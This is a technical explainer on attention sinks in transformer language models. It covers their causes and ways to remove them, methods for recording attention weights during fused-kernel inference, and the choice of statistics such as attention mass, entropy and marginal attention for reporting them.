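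Training length had a much stronger effect on sinks. When Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions beyond 1,024, the sink ratio fell from 46% to 13% and the largest activation grew tenfold, but perplexity, a measure of prediction error, did not change. They infer that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby text is enough to predict the next token.

### Why models learn sinks

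Ran-Milo proves that a softmax transformer must use an attention sink to solve one kind of task. Each input starts with a marker that has no content. One later token, at a random position, is a trigger, and all tokens except the marker carry random content from a continuous distribution with bounded density. The model must output the average of all tokens so far, excluding the marker, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

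The first theorem covers a single attention layer with one head and no feed-forward part. For any ε and δ above zero, there is an error threshold such that every model whose worst-case error over all possible inputs is below it gives the marker a weight of at least 1 − ε at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a stack of several such layers, the second theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink of this strength at one or more non-trigger positions.

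The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an ordinary token gets substantial weight at a position where the output must be zero. The head's value matrix then has to shrink that token's content to almost nothing. But the same matrix must also pass that content to the trigger. Only the marker can get substantial weight at such a position, because it has no content to add to the output.

Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task without any sink. It uses ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1 as softmax does. The sink is therefore caused by that constraint and not by the task itself.

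The theorems don't show that any particular head in a language model needs a sink. The first theorem fails with even one more head in the same layer, because the two heads could average the content with opposite signs and cancel each other out at ordinary positions. In Ran-Milo's experiments, however, a trained model with two layers of two heads developed strong sinks in all four heads.

The fixed total doesn't explain why the sink is usually the first token. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, attribute this to variance. Averaging reduces the variance of later tokens' vectors but not of the first token's, so the first token stands out. To test this, they let the token at index 10 in Llama-2-7B attend only to itself, and it became a new sink. Amplifying its deviation from the average value had the same effect, but lengthening its vector did not.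 A mask added for another purpose, such as isolating a document, could create a sink in the same way.

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's own vector. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) replaced the first position's vector with the second's, and average attention to the first token fell from 56.3% to 1.7%. When they erased the first token's own vector instead, average attention to it was still 56.1%. Other architectures form sinks without such position vectors, so a remedy that works in one model may fail in another.

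Two further explanations concern what the model gains from sinks. In work that Ran-Milo summarises, Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, because weight on the first token doesn't blend other tokens' vectors together. Others argue that heads attend to the sink when they are idle. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to varied tokens in code but mostly to the first token in Wikipedia text. All these accounts can be true together, and under each of them a sink holds little content.

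That last assumption needs checking in each head. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink with similar attention patterns in vision transformers. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, so the heads were close to idle. Others had value vectors of ordinary length and broadcast the same vector to every position. Fesser and colleagues did not test language models, but their check takes little compute wherever the value vectors are available.

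### Removing sinks

**Learned sink logits** let a head withhold weight without using a real token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned constant b for each head to the softmax denominator:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(b) + exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)]

In the earlier three-word example, a sink logit of 2 would reduce the weights on "The", "cat" and "slept" from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. The remaining 0.40 goes to no token. A recording tool that rescales the weights to sum to 1 would hide this.

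In *Attention Drift*, Eldenk, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) saw no sink on gpt-oss's first token, but they found a weak concentration of attention on recurring template tokens in a small companion model that drafts text for gpt-oss. They don't compare gpt-oss with a version that lacks the sink logit, so the sink logit's effect on quality remains unclear.

**Gated attention** multiplies a head's output, after softmax, by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector. The head can therefore contribute almost nothing, wherever it attends. Qwen3-Next uses such gates. Qiu and colleagues tested several versions in 15-billion-parameter models trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU in the table below is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

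| Gate | Attention on first token | Average largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 | 58.8 |
| One per entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 | 60.8 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 | 60.1 |
| Shared across heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 | 60.1 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 | 59.2 |

The gain in quality from gating probably has little to do with the sink. Shared gates left 30% of attention on the first token but still achieved about 85% of the best version's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the non-linear step that a gate adds between two linear maps. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues, a similar gate cut the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.5%, but perplexity fell only from 10.1 to 10.0.

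Gates made a larger difference when Qiu and colleagues extended the context beyond the training length. On RULER, a set of long-context tasks, smaller models with and without gates scored about the same at 32,000 tokens, 79.8 and 79.5. After YaRN extended both to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated model scored 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks adapt poorly when YaRN changes the rotations, but they offer no proof.

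Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the effect of gating in models of about a million parameters. Gating also makes attention weights harder to interpret. In the best version above, the gates averaged 0.116, so a head could give a passage most of its attention weight and still pass on almost none of the passage's information. Anyone measuring attention in a gated model therefore needs to record the gate values too.

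**Pruning** removes the heads with the strongest sinks from a trained model. Sok and colleagues ranked heads by their average attention weight on the first token and zeroed the output of the top-ranked heads, without retraining. The accuracies below are averages over eight multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Pruned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
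| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% | 69.4% | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% | 63.1% | 7.7 | 20.6 |

Many sink heads can evidently be removed without much harm to performance on multiple-choice questions, but removing them does more harm to the prediction of ordinary text, as the jump in Llama's perplexity shows. Sok and colleagues chose the heads by their behaviour on MMLU, and a head that is idle there may be active on code. Removing sink heads is also much safer than removing the sink itself, because models that have learned to rely on an initial marker can get substantially worse without it.

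A milder option is to weaken the sink. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, masked a tenth of the entries that feed attention in Qwen3-4B, choosing those that the model's normalisation amplifies most. The MMLU score rose slightly, from 53.8 to 54.3.

### Where attention goes in Mistral-7B

Oskin measured how all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B distribute their attention in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Sinks received 59.8% of the total. Oskin reports the other categories as shares of the remainder, and the last column here converts them to shares of the total.

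| Where the weight falls | Share of non-sink attention | Share of all attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks | – | 59.8% |
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% | 21.1% |
| Content words further back | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Function words and punctuation further back | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, and adjacent tokens | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks | 5.8% | 2.3% |

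The 59.8% depends on a broad definition of a sink, which includes every token in the first 64 positions, all newlines, and any token that receives more than 5% of a passage's attention. In a deployed model, the first 64 positions often hold the start of the system prompt, so an auditor who used this definition would discard some of the attention they meant to measure.

Few heads are idle all the time. The median head put 90% or more of its weight on sinks for only 3.8% of tokens, though for a quarter of heads the figure was at least 22.6%. Layers also differ, with sinks receiving 84% of the attention in layer 2 but between 35 and 39% in layers 0 and 13. Averages over the whole model hide the few heads that are useful at long range. Oskin identified 13 heads, all in layers 15 to 22, that reliably find an earlier occurrence of the current word and use it to predict the next one.

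This census covers only Mistral-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, Oskin measured how much predictions depend on the sink's position. The model kept the sink and a window of recent tokens, and the window moved steadily further from the start of the text. By a million tokens, the loss had risen by more than one nat, so the model gave the correct next token less than 37% of its former probability, on a geometric average. Mistral-7B's loss rose by more than half a nat. When Oskin re-encoded the sink's key at a position within the training range, neither model got worse.

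### Why some positions get more attention

The causal mask favours early tokens because more tokens can attend to them. This happens even if every token spreads its weight evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. In a context of 1,000 tokens, the first token would then receive an average weight of 0.75%, the 500th 0.07% and the last 0.0001%. Any statistic that averages over all attending tokens has the same bias. Early tokens also have more tokens after them that can relay their information.

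With rotary position encoding, fewer of a key's entries can match a query consistently as the distance between them grows. In Mistral-7B, each of a key's 64 pairs of entries rotates at a different rate. The fastest pair completes a turn every six tokens and the slowest every five million. A pair gives a consistent match only if it turns by less than about a radian between the query and the key. Oskin counts 39 pairs that meet this condition at a distance of 200 tokens, but only 15 at 32,000. The slowest 15 pairs contributed 59% of the logit between a query and a distant key.

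Matches with distant tokens depend little on exact position. Oskin hid seven-digit codes in long texts and changed the positions that Mistral-7B's cache recorded for them. The model still found every code under 25 changes, including one that gave all distant tokens the same position. It failed when a code was recorded at the current token's position, and it did worse when recorded positions fell outside the training range.

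Distance matters much more when a question and a passage share no words. Oskin asked models about items that had three similar decoys elsewhere in the text. When the question named the item, Mistral-7B answered correctly about nine times in ten at 32,000 tokens, as did Llama-3.1-70B at 128,000. When the question only described the item, the models did at least as well if the item was a thousand tokens back, but the accuracy of every model tested fell to between 0 and 16% at the longer distances. A test whose question repeats a word from the passage can therefore greatly overestimate how well a model uses distant text.

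A fact's position in the context also affects recall. Rizwan and colleagues review earlier findings that models answer best when the relevant fact is near the beginning or end of the context and worst when it is in the middle, and that large models usually do better with facts near the end than near the beginning. In their own experiments, this position bias and the strength of the attention sink changed independently. Their models are too small to show whether this holds for large ones, but a model without a sink may still use its context unevenly.

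### Measuring a head with an 80% sink

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention weight to the first token in a context of 10,000 tokens, 5% to a 500-token system prompt, and 15% to the remaining 9,499 tokens. The prompt makes up 5% of the context and gets 5% of the weight, so the head appears not to favor it. But the prompt gets a quarter of the weight that doesn't go to the sink, which is five times its share of the length. A report needs both figures because the quarter measures how much the head favors the prompt among ordinary tokens, while the 5% measures how much of the prompt's information reaches the head's output.

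The boundary of the span matters even more. If the first token is counted as part of the system prompt, the prompt's attention mass becomes 85%. The sink may also be on a different token. Eldenk and colleagues found it on the first token in Llama and the second in Qwen, whereas Shi and colleagues found Qwen3-4B's massive activations on the first. One therefore has to locate the sink in each model and check whether its value vector carries information. To separate the effect of the prompt's content from that of its position, one can replace the prompt with neutral text of the same length and measure again.

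Sinks also complicate predictions for longer contexts, because the number of ordinary tokens grows while there is still only one sink. If the context grows to 100,000 tokens with similar text, the simple odds calculation, which scales up the sink along with the ordinary tokens, predicts that the prompt's attention mass will fall from 5% to 0.5%. If all logits keep their old distribution, however, the sink's share drops to 33% and the prompt keeps 2.1%. If the head instead maintains its sink at 80%, as the strongest sink heads tend to, the prompt gets 0.6%. Choosing between these predictions requires measuring the sink's weight at the longer length.

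## Recording attention weights during inference

Measuring attention to a sink or a system prompt at full context length requires weights that most inference software never stores. At 131,072 tokens, one head's full matrix takes about 34 GB at two bytes per weight, or 17 GB without the half that the causal mask sets to zero. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 such matrices, and storing them in full takes about 35 TB for a single prompt. Each decoding step adds one row per head, about 268 MB across all heads, so an answer of 1,000 tokens adds about 268 GB.

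### How FlashAttention avoids storing the weights

FlashAttention is the best-known family of fused attention kernels. It saves time mainly by moving less data between a graphics processor's large main memory and its small, fast on-chip memory. Ohayon, Lamprecht and colleagues (2025), in *Block Sparse Flash Attention*, set out the steps of its second version. The kernel divides the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in on-chip memory. For each block of queries, it goes through the blocks of keys in turn and keeps three running results per query:

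- m, the largest logit so far;
- ℓ, the sum of exp(logit − m) so far;
- the sum of the value vectors so far, each multiplied by its exp(logit − m).

When a new block contains a logit larger than m, the kernel updates m and rescales ℓ and the summed values to match. After the last block, it divides the summed values by ℓ, which gives the same output as ordinary attention.

No weight is final until the last block, because the softmax denominator is still incomplete, and by then the kernel has discarded the earlier logits. It can, however, keep one number per query, the log-sum-exp:

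Lᵢ = m + ln ℓ = ln[exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)]

This number is the logarithm of the softmax normaliser. With it, any weight can be computed exactly from its own logit, since aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ − Lᵢ). If the first block in the "The cat slept" example holds "The" and "cat" and the second holds "slept", then m is 2 throughout, ℓ is 1.37 after the first block and 1.50 after the second, and L is 2.41. The weight of "cat" is exp(1 − 2.41), or 0.24, as before.

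Training uses Lᵢ to compute gradients. At inference, some kernels return Lᵢ on request. If a kernel doesn't, one can recompute Lᵢ from the query and all the keys that the query can attend to.

The table compares the ways of recording attention for a model with the same dimensions as Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, 32 heads per layer, 8 sets of keys per layer and 128 numbers per key.

| Method | Storage for a prompt of 131,072 tokens | Best used for |
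|---|---|---|
| Unfused attention, all weights | 35 TB | Contexts of a few thousand tokens |
| All queries and keys, to recompute rows | 43 GB | Particular tokens, including ones chosen afterwards |
| Summed weights per token and head | 0.5 GB | Totals over a whole prompt |
| All weights in 10 of the 32 layers | 11 TB, or 84 MB per decoding step | Watching known layers during decoding |
| 1,000 sampled queries and all keys | 9 GB | Averages over a long run |

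### Using unfused attention

The simplest method is to switch off the fused kernel. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running open models, one setting selects the unfused version, called "eager". *Attention backends*, from Hugging Face, explains that this version builds the full attention matrix in memory. At 4,096 tokens, all 1,024 matrices together take 34 GB. Reducing each layer's weights to span totals before computing the next layer cuts this to about 1 GB at a time. At 131,072 tokens, even one layer would need 1.1 TB.

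Unfused attention is therefore most useful as a reference for checking a faster recording method. One can run the same short prompt through both and compare the weights.

The library also accepts custom attention functions that return weights, but each one needs a mask function registered under the same name. Otherwise the library passes no mask, and the causal mask or a sliding window can disappear without an error message. A simple test is to confirm that every weight on a later token is zero.

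### Recomputing selected rows

For long contexts, one can save the queries and keys while the fused kernel runs normally, then compute only the attention rows of interest. The saved queries and keys must include the rotary rotation, since the logits depend on it.

*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) applies this to research agents, models that search the web over many turns. The researchers ran 150 finished transcripts for each of three Qwen models through vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. Because of the causal mask, a token's queries and keys don't depend on later tokens, so one pass over each transcript was enough to study every step. They computed attention weights only for the first token of each block of reasoning and summed them by turn and by type of text, such as earlier reasoning or search results.

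In the smallest model, this method needs about 82 kilobytes per token, or 8 GB for a transcript of 100,000 tokens. The full matrices for the same heads would take 2.6 TB. But the method records only one query per block, which is weak evidence about the rest of the block. Only every fourth layer in these models uses softmax attention, and the other layers can carry information without producing any attention weights. The softmax layers are also gated, so a head may pass on very little of what it attends to.

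*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents this method as a plug-in. The user lists the heads to record in a configuration file. The paper's example for an 8-billion-parameter Granite model lists 41 heads and saves only the last token's query, which is enough to compute a score per prompt but not to study a whole answer.

### Summing weights without storing them

Some uses of attention weights require only the total attention each token receives. In *Learning how to Forget*, Seeger, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed these totals for H2O, a method that keeps the KV cache at a fixed size by evicting the tokens that have received the least attention. They knew of no fast kernel that returned the totals, so they derived them from two ordinary attention calls.

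The total for token j is the sum of its weights over all queries i:

wⱼ = Σᵢ exp(sᵢⱼ − Lᵢ) = Σᵢ exp(sᵢⱼ) · exp(−Lᵢ)

The last expression looks like attention in which token j is the query, the tokens i are the keys, and exp(−Lᵢ) is the value at token i. Only the normalisation is missing. The calculation therefore has three steps:

1. Run attention as usual and keep Lᵢ for every query.
2. Run it again with queries and keys swapped, the causal mask reversed and exp(−Lᵢ) as the values. This returns yⱼ = Σᵢ exp(sᵢⱼ − Rⱼ) · exp(−Lᵢ), where Rⱼ is the second call's own log-sum-exp.
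3. Multiply by exp(Rⱼ) to undo the second normalisation, so that wⱼ = exp(Rⱼ) · yⱼ.

The exponentials can become too large or small for 16-bit numbers, so Seeger and colleagues subtract L̄, the average of the Lᵢ, from both Lᵢ and Rⱼ. The values become exp(−(Lᵢ − L̄)) and the final factor becomes exp(Rⱼ − L̄), which leaves the product unchanged.

The calculation takes at most twice as much computation as attention alone. It runs on FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for custom attention patterns that can return the log-sum-exp. Seeger and colleagues also wrote a faster version that runs alongside a fused kernel. With it, their training steps took 1 to 4% longer under H2O than under simpler eviction rules that need no attention totals. They also describe, but have not built, a single kernel that could do the whole job by keeping each block's exponentials until Lᵢ is known.

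Adding attention weights over queries irreversibly discards each query's contribution. A total of 1 could come from one query that gave a token all its attention or from 1,000 queries that each gave it 0.001. The second call can keep some of this detail if its values have one column per group of queries, with zeros for queries outside the group. For example, one column could cover the user's question and another the model's answer.

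One can also sum attention weights over keys and keep each query separate. *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for video models, which use the same kind of kernel. For each query, the method stores the log-sum-exp of the logits within each block of keys. Once Lᵢ is known, exp(block value − Lᵢ) gives the block's exact attention mass. If the blocks matched the boundaries of the system prompt and the retrieved pages, this would give each span's attention mass with one stored number per query and span. The normaliser has to come from the same run. An earlier method reused one from a previous step, so the masses no longer added up to 1.

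### Recording fewer layers or fewer queries

During decoding, a recorder can use unfused attention in a few layers and keep the fused kernel in the rest. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) do this in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* to track which parts of an image a model relies on as it reasons. To save memory, they favour layers 11 to 20, which they found most informative, and average the weights over each reasoning step as soon as it ends. But the paper also describes using all layers in one passage and only the last layer in another. Readers can't tell which layers produced the results, so anyone reporting attention from selected layers should list them. The selection also has to be based on earlier measurements of the same model, because the recording contains no data on the layers it skips.

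Recording attention for only a sample of queries makes it possible to keep data from every layer. An attention mass lies between 0 and 1, so the average over 1,000 randomly chosen queries has a standard error of at most 0.016. An error of that size is acceptable for a mass of 0.3 but may be too large for one of 0.01. A bigger problem is that random sampling can miss rare events. If 13 of 131,072 tokens attend strongly to a malicious instruction, a random sample of 1,000 will miss all of them about 90% of the time. It is safer to add to the sample every token where the model makes a decision, such as the start of an answer or a tool call.

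Shortening the context is a poor substitute for sampling. Oskin's census of Mistral-7B used passages of only 2,048 tokens, and Oskin did not test whether the individual heads that attend to distant tokens in those passages also attend across much longer distances.

### Errors to check for

Recomputed attention weights can be wrong if the recomputation uses a different kernel from the deployed model. vLLM alone has several attention backends, most of them wrappers around libraries such as FlashAttention and FlashInfer, according to *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025). Some kernels also compute something different from full attention. Ohayon and colleagues built one that skips blocks whose highest logit falls below a threshold and leaves them out of the softmax sum. If a full recomputation puts 10% of the weight on skipped blocks, the deployed kernel gave those blocks no weight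 and gave every other token 11% more than the recomputation shows.

Software updates can cause similar errors. *PQ-HSA* (2026) reports that vLLM changed how it arranges keys and values in the cache between versions 0.8.5 and 0.29.0. A recorder written for the old layout could read the wrong numbers as keys.

Recording can also change a model's output. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, found that capturing queries and keys from a small Qwen model slightly changed its output in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, because the capture prevented the compiler from merging some operations. The output was identical in 32-bit arithmetic. Even a tiny change can alter which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer, so a replay should feed the model the original answer instead of generating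 a new one.

Reduced precision can distort recorded attention weights. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so rounding a logit in that range can change its weight by about 6%. Small weights can also be lost from sums. At 131,072 tokens, the average weight is about 0.000008, and adding it to a bfloat16 total of 0.5 leaves the total unchanged. Recording code should therefore compute logits and totals in 32-bit precision. If the deployed model compresses its KV cache, the code should start from the compressed keys, because the kernel used those.

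When 32 heads share 8 sets of keys, the recorder has to match each head's queries with the right set. A wrong match still produces weights that look plausible. If a model is split across several graphics processors, joining the parts in the wrong order can also produce wrong weights that look plausible.

Some layers use a local window, which lets them attend only to the last few thousand tokens. Recomputing their weights over the whole context gives some weight to tokens outside the window and too little to those inside it.

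Under H2O, each head can evict different tokens from the cache, and new tokens fill the vacated slots, so the order of the cache no longer matches the order of the text. Recording attention therefore requires tracking the original position of the token in every slot at every step, and saving any keys that will be needed later before they are evicted. Seeger and colleagues log all evictions for training, and the same kind of log would make it possible to reconstruct which tokens each head could attend to.

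Two tests catch most of these errors. The first is to sum each row of weights recomputed with the kernel's own Lᵢ. The total should be 1, apart from any share that goes to a learned sink logit. This test is worthless if the recorder normalises the weights itself, because the total is then always 1. The second is to multiply the recomputed weights by the value vectors and compare the result with the head's actual output. Yu and colleagues could capture both the values and the output without changing the model's results.

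### What serving software and hosted models provide

In 2026, access to attention weights still depends mostly on who runs the model. Hugging Face's library can return the weights directly, but it must use unfused attention to do so. Ko and colleagues report that the serving program vLLM gives no access to attention without an add-on such as theirs. Yu and colleagues describe limited extraction or plug-in mechanisms in vLLM and another serving program, SGLang, as well as debugging outputs in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM.

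DMI-Lib copies internal data out of a running model in the background. It slowed batch processing by 0.4% to 6.8% and online serving by about 6% on average. It can't capture attention weights under FlashAttention or FlashInfer without changes to the kernel, so users have to recompute them from queries and keys. When data arrives faster than the connection to main memory can carry it, the operator has to choose between slowing the model and dropping some requests from the record. The second option may leave gaps in the record during the busiest periods.

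Users of hosted models usually get only the generated text and sometimes its token probabilities, and they can't work out attention weights from either. If the host runs vLLM, it could install the plug-in, which also works on a live server, and pass on the results. Users can replay their conversations on their own hardware if the model's parameters are public and they know the exact model version, the numerical format and every token of the context, including any system prompt the host adds. The replay shows what the model does on the user's machine, but it doesn't prove that the host ran the same computation. If the model is closed and its operator shares no internal data, users can only run behavioural tests.

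## Choosing a statistic for attention

Anyone who reports on recorded attention weights has to reduce them to a few numbers. The choice of statistic matters because two heads can have the same value for one statistic and very different values for another.

### Five statistics

The table defines each statistic for one head's attention weights from token i to the n tokens it can attend to. The span S contains k of those tokens. The matrix W converts the head's output to the width of the residual stream, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector.

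| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | M = sum of aᵢⱼ over the tokens j in S | The share of the head's attention on the span |
| Relative mass | M ÷ (k/n) | How strongly the head favours the span for its length (1 is an even share) |
| Effective number of tokens | exp(H), where H = −Σ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ | How widely the head spreads its attention |
| Coverage count | The fewest tokens whose weights sum to at least p | How many tokens one must keep to retain a share p of the attention |
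| Value-weighted attention | aᵢⱼ · ‖W vⱼ‖ | The size of what the head writes from token j |

**Attention mass** is useful for questions about a particular span. For example, *FocuSFT* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method for long contexts and reports that 13.5% of attention went to the content of the context after standard fine-tuning, compared with 41.4% after the new method. But a long span can have a large mass just because it contains many tokens.

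**Relative mass** corrects for length by dividing a span's share of the attention by its share of the tokens. Suppose that in a context of 200,000 tokens, a 500-token system prompt has a mass of 5% and a 50,000-token web page has 40%. The page has eight times the mass, but its relative mass is 1.6, compared with 20 for the prompt.

**Entropy** (H) is easier to interpret when converted to an effective number of tokens, exp(H). If a head divides its attention evenly among 50 tokens, exp(H) is 50, regardless of which tokens they are. Hu and colleagues compared two sparse designs, HiLS and Native Sparse Attention, and both kept their entropy nearly constant as the context grew. Yet at 64,000 tokens, HiLS ranked a block containing the required fact first in at least one layer for 98% of prompts, compared with 10% for Native Sparse Attention.

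**Coverage counts** are useful for deciding how much of the KV cache to read. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) counts the tokens needed to collect 75% of the last token's attention, and finds that only a small number out of 4,000 are needed, especially in deeper layers. *vAttention* (Desai, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) shows that the count also varies between heads and between queries. *Tactic* (2025) therefore proposes fixing the share of attention to retain and letting the number of tokens vary.

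**Value-weighted attention** accounts for the size of the value vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed the measure, and *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that in GPT-2, tokens that receive little attention can have much longer value vectors. In the "The cat slept" example, value weighting cuts the share of "The" from 67% to 7% and raises that of "cat" from 24% to 79%.

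Value weighting ignores direction, so two contributions that point in opposite directions both count in full even though they cancel in the head's output.

### Two heads with the same entropy

Suppose that head A gives half its attention to the first token and divides the other half evenly among 1,000 tokens. Head B divides all its attention evenly among 63 tokens.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
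| Effective number of tokens | 63 | 63 |
| Tokens needed for 50% of the attention | 1 | 32 |
| Tokens needed for 90% of the attention | 801 | 57 |

Heads A and B have the same entropy. If a deployer used that figure to decide to keep the 60 most-attended tokens for each head, head B would retain 95% of its attention and head A only 53%. Counting how many tokens it takes to cover each of two different shares of a head's attention shows head A's long tail, which a single entropy figure doesn't show.

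### Marginal attention

The largest comparison of attention across models uses a value-weighted average. Maiorca and colleagues take the value-weighted attention that token j receives in one head and average it over all n positions in a document:

mⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ · ‖W vⱼ‖

They call this marginal attention. Each document then has a table of values with one row per head and one column per token, which they reduce in two ways:

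- The **token profile** averages over heads. After division by the total, it gives each token's share of the attention from the whole model.
- The **head profile** adds up each head's values over all tokens, divides by the total and averages the result over documents. It gives each head's share.

Without value weighting, all heads would have equal shares in the head profile, because each head's attention weights sum to 1 at each position. The weighted profile measures how much each head writes from the tokens it attends to.

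Maiorca and colleagues computed token profiles for 67 open models on 850 documents, 50 from each of 17 kinds of text. The models come from 28 architectures and have 0.27 to 117 billion parameters. Because the models divide text into tokens differently, the researchers assigned each token's value to the characters it covers. They also removed the average effect of position before computing rank correlations. They used 170 of the documents for the head profiles.

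| Profile | Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One model and the consensus of the other 66, same document | 0.87 |
| Token | Two models, same document | 0.76 |
| Token | One model and the others' consensus on a different document | 0.02 |
| Head | One model, two halves of the documents | 0.99 |
| Head | One model, one document and the average of the rest | 0.95 |
| Head | Two models with different architectures | 0.37 |

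Which tokens receive attention thus depends largely on the text. Punctuation doesn't explain the agreement, which rose slightly when the researchers deleted punctuation and spaces. Value weighting doesn't explain it either, because unweighted attention gave 0.86. Ten copies of a small model that differed only in their random seed agreed with one another's average at 0.94, so 0.87 is fairly close to the highest agreement one could expect. Agreement fell to 0.61 on artificial text such as random DNA letters.

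The head profile is a property of the model. Heads in different models don't correspond to one another, so the researchers grouped them into ten depth ranges to calculate the 0.37. They grouped heads the same way for the 0.99 but compared individual heads for the 0.95.

Given these results, a user of a closed model can run open models on the same document to estimate which passages attract the most attention overall. The estimate from one open model should correlate with the closed model's attention at about 0.76, and the average of five at about 0.84. A deployer can also measure a model's head profile once and reuse it for other documents. The profile should also apply to fine-tuned versions, since models and the versions trained from them agreed at 0.99, but a model with a new architecture needs a new measurement.

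The predictions concern ranks, so they don't give the attention mass on a system prompt. They also come from documents of at most 2,048 tokens, and nobody has shown that they hold at 200,000 tokens.

Averaging can also hide large changes in the few attention weights that matter. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 336 heads, so if one head gives a token all its attention at a single position, the token's unweighted share rises by only 0.3% of what an average token receives. Yet attention at that position might determine whether the model follows a malicious instruction.

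### Attention before and after HIPO training

Span statistics can also show whether training has changed a model's attention. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to satisfy the user as far as possible while keeping compliance with the system prompt above a set threshold. It then used 200 prompts to compare Qwen3-1.7B's attention before and after training.

They recorded attention at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer starts. In each layer, they kept only the heads that attend furthest back on average, then averaged over those heads and all layers. Distance runs from 0 at the last token to 1 at the first.

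| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SysMass: mass on the system prompt | 0.8222 | 0.8272 |
| UserMass: mass on the user's prompt | 0.0991 | 0.0951 |
| Centroid: average distance, weighted by attention | 0.7159 | 0.7210 |
| FarMass: mass on the furthest 20% of the prompt | 0.6362 | 0.6418 |
| NearMass: mass on the nearest 20% | 0.2083 | 0.2034 |
| SysMass ÷ UserMass, averaged over prompts | 9.22 | 9.72 |

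All the measures moved towards the system prompt. Chen and colleagues call the shift statistically significant, but it is very small. Adding 0.035 to the logits of the system prompt in a single head with this SysMass would have the same effect. Behaviour changed much more. When the system prompt and the user conflicted, the average compliance score, as judged by another model, rose from 0.56 to 0.70.

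The researchers present the shift as a sign of how the training works, not as strict causal proof. Half a percentage point of attention seems too little to explain the improvement by itself. Training may have changed what the heads read from the system prompt, or what later layers do with it, without changing the attention weights much.

The choice of measure affects how large the shift appears. SysMass rose by 0.6% of its original value, but the ratio of SysMass to UserMass rose by 5.4%, because UserMass is small. SysMass is also high partly because the system prompt comes first and the selected heads are those that look furthest back. If the attention sink is on the first token, SysMass includes it, and reporting the sink separately would show whether the instructions themselves gained attention.

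### Which heads and layers to include

Averaging attention weights across heads before computing entropy can make a layer of sharply focused heads look unfocused. If 32 heads each put all their attention on a different token, every head has an effective number of 1, but their averaged weights have an effective number of 32. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) averages the weights of all heads in a layer and then computes one entropy, while *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) computes entropy for each head.

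An average over heads also depends on how many heads the model has. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models with the same number of parameters but different head widths. They counted retrieval heads, which attend to a fact hidden in the text when the model has to reproduce it. A version with 96 full-attention heads averaged 7.0 retrieval heads over three training runs, and a version with 24 wider heads averaged 6.3. If each retrieval head gave the fact half its attention and the other heads gave it none, the average over all heads would be 3.6% in the first model and 13% in the second, although about the same number of heads retrieve the fact.

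Reporting the highest value and the median alongside the mean avoids much of this problem. Anyone who reports only selected heads should choose them using different texts from those in the final measurement, or the heads will look more specialised than they are.

### Which query positions to use

Many studies measure attention only at the last token of the prompt. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that the model combines all the preceding context there to predict the next token. This position is reasonable for studying the start of an answer, but attention can change as the answer proceeds. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) found that entropy stayed close to zero for every query in some heads but changed from query to query in others. A single position is a poor sample for heads whose entropy changes.

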